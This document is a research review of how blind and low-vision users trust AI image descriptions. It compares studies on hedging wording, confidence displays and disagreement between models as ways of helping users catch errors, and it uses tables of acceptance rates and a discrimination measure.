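Before the task, participants had rated AI image descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7 for reliability. They rated the individual descriptions in the study at 5.78, even though the researchers had chosen the pictures because they were difficult. Like the participant who would have shared the skateboarder, they did not apply their doubts about AI in general to the description they were judging.

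### Trust in everyday use

People also reported high trust when they photographed their own belongings. In the two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the 20 participants rated the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction. Much of this trust was justified, since 91.8% of the one-sentence descriptions the app first gave of each photograph contained no invented details. But 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions contained false information. For requests to read text or interpret graphics, the rate was 34.6%, and the errors included wrong cooking times and medicine doses.

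Participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of 446 completed diary entries, typically after a check had exposed an error. One man asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese, and the app answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some. Another participant followed directions to a button on a car stereo and found that it wasn't there.

The ratings cover whole diary entries rather than single answers, so they don't show what share of the errors users noticed. They do suggest that trust fell mainly when users found evidence that contradicted the app, and users may not find that evidence in time if the app gives a wrong dose or invents an expiry date. The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. All the participants were also experienced users, and beginners might trust the app either more or less than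 they did.

### Catching errors by comparing descriptions

Chen and colleagues tested an alternative to hedging, a system that showed users where several descriptions of the same picture disagreed instead of describing its own confidence. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every picture three times. Each participant worked through nine pictures, six of them from VizWiz, and had up to four minutes for each.

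Participants received a single description for three of the pictures and a list of all nine descriptions for another three. For the rest, they received a combined description, with alternatives such as "a marble or glass or wood top", and a summary of what the models agreed and disagreed on. The table gives totals over 45 viewings of each kind.

| Claims that participants flagged | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
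|---|---|---|---|
| False | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Not verifiable from the picture | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comment | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description, and a larger share of those flags were correct. When opinions and irrelevant comments are excluded, 78% of the claims they flagged in single descriptions were false or unverifiable, compared with 88% in the combined version. For poor-quality pictures, the figures were 79% and 92%.

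The 4.9 figure overstates how much better people became at catching errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. The researchers counted the errors that participants flagged, not the share of errors they caught. Participants flagged an average of 0.4 false or unverifiable claims per picture with a single description and 2.0 with the combined version. If the single description contained two such claims on average and the combined version contained six, participants would have caught 20% and about 34% of them, a useful but much smaller gain.

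The researchers had also asked participants to look for errors. In daily life, someone who wants to know what's for dinner may not study a list of disagreements. Since every picture was difficult, the study can't show whether the comparison would also make people distrust good descriptions of clear photographs. There is some sign that it would, as one participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

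About 95% of the claims that participants flagged when they had several descriptions were flagged because the descriptions disagreed. Errors that all the models share are therefore hard to catch, which is also a weakness of partial abstention. One participant said she felt secure about the points on which all the models agreed.

### What users say they prefer

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary of agreements and disagreements first. Most found the list of nine descriptions tiring, because a screen reader reads text aloud in order and the listener has to remember what each description contained.

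They were more divided on how the combined description should show support for each alternative. The examples in the table show the four formats for a can that three of nine descriptions identified as pears. A lower average rank means a stronger preference.

| Format | Example | First choice of | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "pears (3 of 3 Claude)" | 5 people | 1.93 |
| Percentage | "pears (33%)" | 4 people | 2.13 |
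| No indicator | "pears" | 4 people | 2.80 |
| Words | "pears (poorly supported)" | 2 people | 3.13 |

Words came last, and several people called them ambiguous or confusing. Those who wanted no indicator found the text more fluent without one. With 15 people, the order of the top two could easily change in another sample. The percentages measure how much the descriptions agree, not how likely they are to be right, and a listener could easily confuse the two.

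In the VizWiz-LF study, blind and low-vision people's preferences differed from their judgements of plausibility. They ranked GPT-4V's and the experts' answers above Gemini's, often because the longer answers contained more information. But they considered Gemini's answers more relevant, since GPT-4V would describe a shirt's surroundings when the question was about its colour. They found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photographs repetitive and unnecessary, except when the blur explained why the model couldn't answer.

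A remark about blur adds little if the model can read the label, but a developer who removed every such remark would also remove the warnings that users valued.

Extra sentences also take time to hear. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI. The replies were typically more than ten times as long as what the participants typed or said. Participants wanted shorter replies when they were in a hurry, but also ways to verify an answer when the stakes were high. Using the same level of caution for every question would meet only one of these wishes.

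People also disagree about how much risk of error to accept. One of the six people MacLeod and colleagues interviewed still preferred more information, even if some of it was false, after learning how wrong some of the captions had been. He wanted to decide for himself what to trust. The woman who checked pictures with her daughter preferred less information, as long as she could rely on it.

### How users check an answer

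For *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind people in the United States about how they use AI tools. Most said they expected errors from both AI tools and sighted helpers, and treated what they heard as provisional. The researchers call this standing scepticism "everyday uncertainty".

How people checked the descriptions depended on what they already knew and what else they could consult. One man was about to microwave a package that Seeing AI had identified as a hot pie, but he checked and found it was macaroni and cheese. A woman shopping for clothes compared the app's description with the shop's label because she wanted at least two sources. Another man used AI descriptions to sort photographs for sharing online. He didn't mind if the model got the type of palm tree wrong, as long as it could tell scenery from people.

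In these cases the users took the part of the description that was reliable enough for the task and didn't need the rest to be right. Several also limited AI to tasks where an error would do little harm, and one participant never used it for anything important.

Prior knowledge can also expose errors, as it did for the survey respondents who heard the wrong names of medicines. *More Than Just Access* (2026) describes a participant who knew the subject well enough to catch a wrong measurement without any warning from the system. Touch can expose some errors too. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said he could tell whether a bottle was square or round by holding it, and would distrust a model that got the shape wrong. But touch wouldn't help someone notice that a model had mistaken a can of pears for a can of peaches, because the cans feel the same.

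Asking the same app repeated questions can also fail to reveal its errors. One of Tang's co-authors, who is blind, tested Be My AI on a radiator's control panel. He switched the buttons on and off and reworded his questions to see whether the descriptions changed too. He learned only later, when he asked his partner, that the app had kept giving false details, such as a green power button when the button wasn't lit. He described this as a turning point in his trust.

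Sighted people can be wrong too. Another participant recounted a post in which an AI tool said someone's hands were on a braille book. A trained visual interpreter from Aira, a service that connects blind people with sighted agents, agreed. Other people later thought the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons. Many participants also hesitated to call a volunteer through Be My Eyes, because the quality of help varied and they would have to explain everything again to a stranger.

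Tang and colleagues conclude that designers should help people compare sources, as well as trying to improve a model's accuracy. This fits Chen and colleagues' results and earlier work on ImageExplorer, a system for exploring pictures by touch. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), blind people became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored a picture this way than when they read a caption.

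Interviews show which checks people know and value, but not how often people carry them out. Nor can they show how many errors people miss, since people can only describe the errors they eventually discovered. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, more than half of the respondents rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person, which suggests that many answers go unchecked. The stakes seem to affect whether people check. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* would always double-check a medicine, although other users rely on AI for medicine labels.

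### Whether hedging corrects trust or moves it

A hedge may correct trust by making people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, or it may move trust from a candid assistant to one that sounds surer. MacLeod and colleagues' experiment offers some support for the first effect, because stressing the chance of error lowered trust only in captions that seemed odd. The remarks about Gemini in the VizWiz-LF study and the praise for the factual-sounding description of the Taylor Swift chart are only suggestive evidence of the second, because no participant in these studies had to choose between a candid assistant and a confident one for a decision of their own.

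An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a candid assistant is asked to identify 100 blurred cans. It answers 40 without hedging, all correctly, and hedges on the other 60, getting 20 right. A second assistant never hedges and gets 15 of those 60 right. The table shows what happens to a user who has access to both.

| What the user does after a hedge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Cans left to check |
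|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the hedged answer | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Switches to the surer assistant | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Checks the can another way | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Every wrong answer from the candid assistant carries a hedge, so the hedges are informative in all three cases, but they protect the user only in the third. If the user switches, they end up slightly worse off than if they had ignored the hedges.

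Sixty checks are also a lot of work. A hedged reply makes them easier if it names the remaining possibilities and the unreadable part of the label. Those details also give a volunteer a specific question to answer. None of these studies compared such a reply with one that only states uncertainty in tests with BLV users.

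## Whether uncertainty wording improves users' decisions

A hedge makes people less likely to accept an answer, which helps them only when the answer is wrong. To find out whether hedges improve decisions, researchers have to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
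| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The gap between the two acceptance rates measures how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones:

D = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

D is 100 percentage points for a user who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. It is 0 for a user who accepts the same share of right and wrong answers, such as one who rejects everything.

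### A hedge on every answer

Suppose an assistant names the contents of 100 cans and gets 70 right. The user cannot check the answers, and accepts 90% of the plain ones and 50% of the hedged ones. The table compares three versions of the assistant that give the same answers but hedge differently.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | D |
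|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 63 | 27 | 70% | 0 |
| Hedges every answer | 35 | 15 | 70% | 0 |
| Hedges 14 right answers and 24 wrong ones | 57 | 17 | 77% | 24 points |

Hedging every answer prevents 12 errors but loses 28 right answers. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than 28/12, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a right answer does good. If errors are that harmful, however, the user would do even better by rejecting every answer. Selective hedging raises D because most of the hedges are on wrong answers.

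The calculation assumes that a hedge affects only whether the user accepts the answer. If it also leads the user to check the answer, even a badly placed hedge can help.

### Random hedges and web searches

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer unaided. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the others received answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether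 an answer was wrong.

| Group | People | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised their accuracy by 9, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could be due to chance. Because half of the AI's answers were right, D equals twice the users' accuracy minus 100%, which gives about 28 points without hedges and 46 with first-person hedges.

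The hedges were random, so they couldn't have shown people where the errors were. People must have found them some other way. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Some also wrote that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to search or open its links. This group was almost equally accurate on hedged (75.7%) and unhedged (73.6%) answers, so the hedges may have made people more careful with unhedged answers too.

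The benefit would probably be smaller with a more accurate assistant. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers. If people rejected wrong answers at the same rates but the AI got only a tenth of the questions wrong, the gain would shrink from 9 points to about 2. People without AI did at least as well as those given hedged answers, and they took less time per question than those whose AI didn't hedge.

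*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) misreports this result, stating that hedging reduced confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. The original paper reports that first-person hedges did improve accuracy. The summary fits only the impersonal hedges, whose accuracy gain was not significant, or the comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within one group.

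### The confidence that readers infer

People can't search the web for every answer, so they often have to judge from the wording alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States do this. Each person read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each was right. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

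The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The models' usual explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in their internal confidence.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident when the models sounded surer and when the explanations were longer, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words. Across the three models, readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence. This is a reason to be cautious about long descriptions of poor photographs, which blind and low-vision raters also found highly plausible.

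Telling a model to sound unsure can also add mistakes. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, and readers' calibration and AUROC both improved. This is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used an assistant that matched its wording this way.

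The matched wording still didn't improve participants' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer was right 39% of the time. They could suspect an error without knowing the right answer. A test that requires an answer to every question doesn't measure the value of that suspicion, but someone with a peach allergy who doubts the AI's reading of "pears" on a can is able to leave it closed.

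### The same phrase in different contexts

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In the trivia experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues found that 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is only four participants.

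The effect of a phrase also depends on what else the assistant says. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, ran three experiments with 50 people each. Participants read a question and the opening of a reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but not the answer. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up later.

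In one experiment, participants used two assistants for the same 30 geography questions. Both assistants used moderate phrases such as "pretty sure", but one mixed them with very confident phrases and the other with hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident assistant and 57.4% with the hesitant one, apparently because these phrases sound more certain alongside frequent hedges. But only 39.8% were willing to work with the hesitant assistant again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

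Participants also relied on moderate phrases more often for mathematics questions (58.5%) than for law questions (49.6%). Friendly openings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by less than 2% on average. The paper's 30% figure comes from comparing people who differed in how competent they found the assistant, so it doesn't show that a greeting raises reliance that much.

A developer who assigns "probably" to confidence scores between 0.6 and 0.8 would need to test the word in the finished assistant, because it could have a different effect in an assistant that hedges half of its replies than in one that rarely hedges.

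### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Some details in an answer can be much more reliable than others, so it seems natural to mark each one separately. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying uncertainty, again using eight medical questions and an AI that answered four correctly. The 192 participants, all US residents, were in four groups of 48. One group saw a single bar for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for the main claim and each supporting or opposing argument (the "relation level"). A third saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability (the "token level"). The fourth saw the answers without any uncertainty display.

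| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Shading individual words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%. Acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by about six points each, so D hardly changed. The shading may have made the unshaded words look verified, but the experiment didn't test this. The lower D for the whole-answer bar could be due to chance, since how strongly people responded to errors did not differ significantly between displays.

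The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. Participants opened a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people relied on the scores instead of checking elsewhere. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information".

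None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. One likely reason is that the researchers deliberately left the scores uncorrected to reflect current practice, and such scores are often too confident when the answer is wrong. The three displays also differed in how the researchers computed and drew the uncertainty, so the results don't isolate the effect of detail.

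### Hedges in a shared visual task

Poelitz and colleagues studied a task in which a person and an AI assemble a pattern from puzzle pieces. Only the person knows the target pattern, and only the AI can see the pieces. The person gives an instruction such as "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left", and the AI picks a piece and reports what it did. If two pieces fit the description, the AI may pick the wrong one.

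In the experiment, 210 people in the United Kingdom took the person's role and judged recorded moves by GPT-4.1, about 36% of which were correct. For each move, they could accept it, undo it, ask the AI to verify it or give a clearer instruction. Different groups received different information about the same moves.

| Information about the move | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | D |
|---|---|---|---|
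| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Message and precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| The same, with hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The same, with hedges chosen by the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped them even though it expressed no doubt, because they could compare it with the piece they wanted. Similarly, a description such as "a yellow label with a picture of pale fruit" lets a user who remembers buying soup notice a problem.

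The hedges on known errors show what ideal placement could achieve. Unlike any real assistant, the researchers knew which moves were wrong. They put hedges on about half of those moves and on none of the right ones. People then did about as well as those who could see the board.

A more realistic version hedged whenever the AI's own uncertainty passed a threshold. It hedged on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedges were on errors. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. Users accepted the right moves that had a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% in the group that received only descriptions. They accepted the wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often than that group did, 62% compared with 56%.

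Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good, but their evidence of harm is weak because the drop in D compared with descriptions alone was not statistically significant. Well-placed hedges did significantly better than the realistic ones.

Similar-looking pieces help explain why the AI's uncertainty was a poor guide. In separate tests, adding them to the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the uncertainty. The model usually concentrated its probability on one look-alike instead of spreading it over several. Cans from the same product range could cause the same problem.

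### Confidence scores for skin photographs

Numerical confidence can be as hard to use as verbal expressions of uncertainty. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 laypeople to judge whether 15 photographs of skin showed cancer or a harmless mole. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 photographs. Its confidence was shown in one of three formats, or not at all.

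People should be more willing to adopt an AI's suggestion when the AI is more confident. The AI's confidence had no detectable effect on whether people changed their answer when researchers showed it as a percentage, either raw or calibrated. It did have an effect when they showed it as a frequency, stating how many of 100 similar pictures the AI would label benign and how many of those would actually be benign. The frequency format gave two numbers instead of one, so the extra information may have contributed to the effect.

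No format reduced over-reliance. When people had first disagreed with a wrong suggestion, they switched to it in 44% of cases without a confidence score and in 50% to 61% with one. There were only 86 such cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The participants' own judgement had some value. For example, 86% of them had recognised a cancer that the AI called benign with a raw confidence of 94%. Overall, participants were right 53% of the time before they received the AI's suggestion and 67% afterwards, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

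### Questions before an answer

An assistant that is unsure can also ask a question, such as which of three jars the user means. This may change how people treat the answer that follows. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Some of the AI's answers then broke a stated requirement, for example by planning a two-week wait when the lock was needed within one week.

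After the AI asked its questions, participants accepted 76% of correct answers unchanged, up from 61%, and 52% of faulty ones, up from 39%. The gap between the two rates (D) therefore barely changed, rising from 22 to 24 points. Average review time fell from 81 to 55 seconds. Participants accepted 60% of answers with errors in the parts the AI had asked about, compared with 43% of answers with errors elsewhere.

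The experiment used text, and its questions were about preferences rather than missing evidence. Still, a user who has answered a question or taken a second photograph may assume that the assistant has resolved the problem. If the new picture is also unclear, the assistant needs to say so.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the conditions under which people had to judge an AI's answers in five of these experiments.

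| Experiment | Connection between uncertainty signals and errors | Ways to check | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | Links and web search | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Moderate, in the simulated matching | Own knowledge | No |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Uncorrected model scores | Links and web search | No |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Perfect precision or close to random | Description or view of the board | Yes, puzzle pieces |
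| Cao and colleagues | Scores corrected for calibration in two formats | Own view of the photograph | Yes, skin |

Random hedges improved decisions in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but nearly random ones didn't help in the puzzle task. The most plausible explanation is that a hedge on a medical answer could prompt a web search, which brought new information. People who judged a recorded puzzle move already had a description of the chosen piece. A hedge couldn't lead them to more information, because the AI didn't reply if they asked it to verify the move. But being able to check isn't enough. Participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues could search too, but the medical questions remained difficult, and one display discouraged them from searching.

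The consequences of a mistake also affect how people respond. In the skin experiment, participants first answered "cancer" in 59% of judgements, although only 3 of the 15 photographs showed cancer and the researchers had told them it was less likely. They apparently considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm. In *REL-A.I*, a wrong choice lost players only points, which didn't affect their pay. If a win and a loss counted equally, players needed only 50% certainty to justify relying on an answer. Someone who needs 90% certainty because of an allergy should rely on "I'm pretty sure" less often than those players did.

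The results on wording probably carry over in part to photographs, since users read or hear "I'm not sure" in much the same way whatever the question. The effects on decisions are less certain to carry over. Neither image experiment used blurred or badly framed pictures of household products, and Poelitz and colleagues excluded people with visual impairments. Their participants had to judge a visual choice from words alone, as a blind user does, but they knew which piece they wanted. Someone who asks "What is this?" may have no expectation to check the reply against.

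Red shading and diagrams would also need a spoken equivalent. The closest is probably a hedge on one detail, as in "Great Value, possibly peaches". If shading made the unshaded words more credible, hedging only "peaches" could likewise make the brand name more believable, even when it is wrong.

A web search can't show which fruit is in a particular can. If the product has a readable barcode, the user could scan it to check the answer, as users did with web searches for medical questions, and even an imprecise hedge might then be useful. But a barcode usually doesn't contain the expiry date, so a user who hears "probably June" needs a better photograph or another person to check it.
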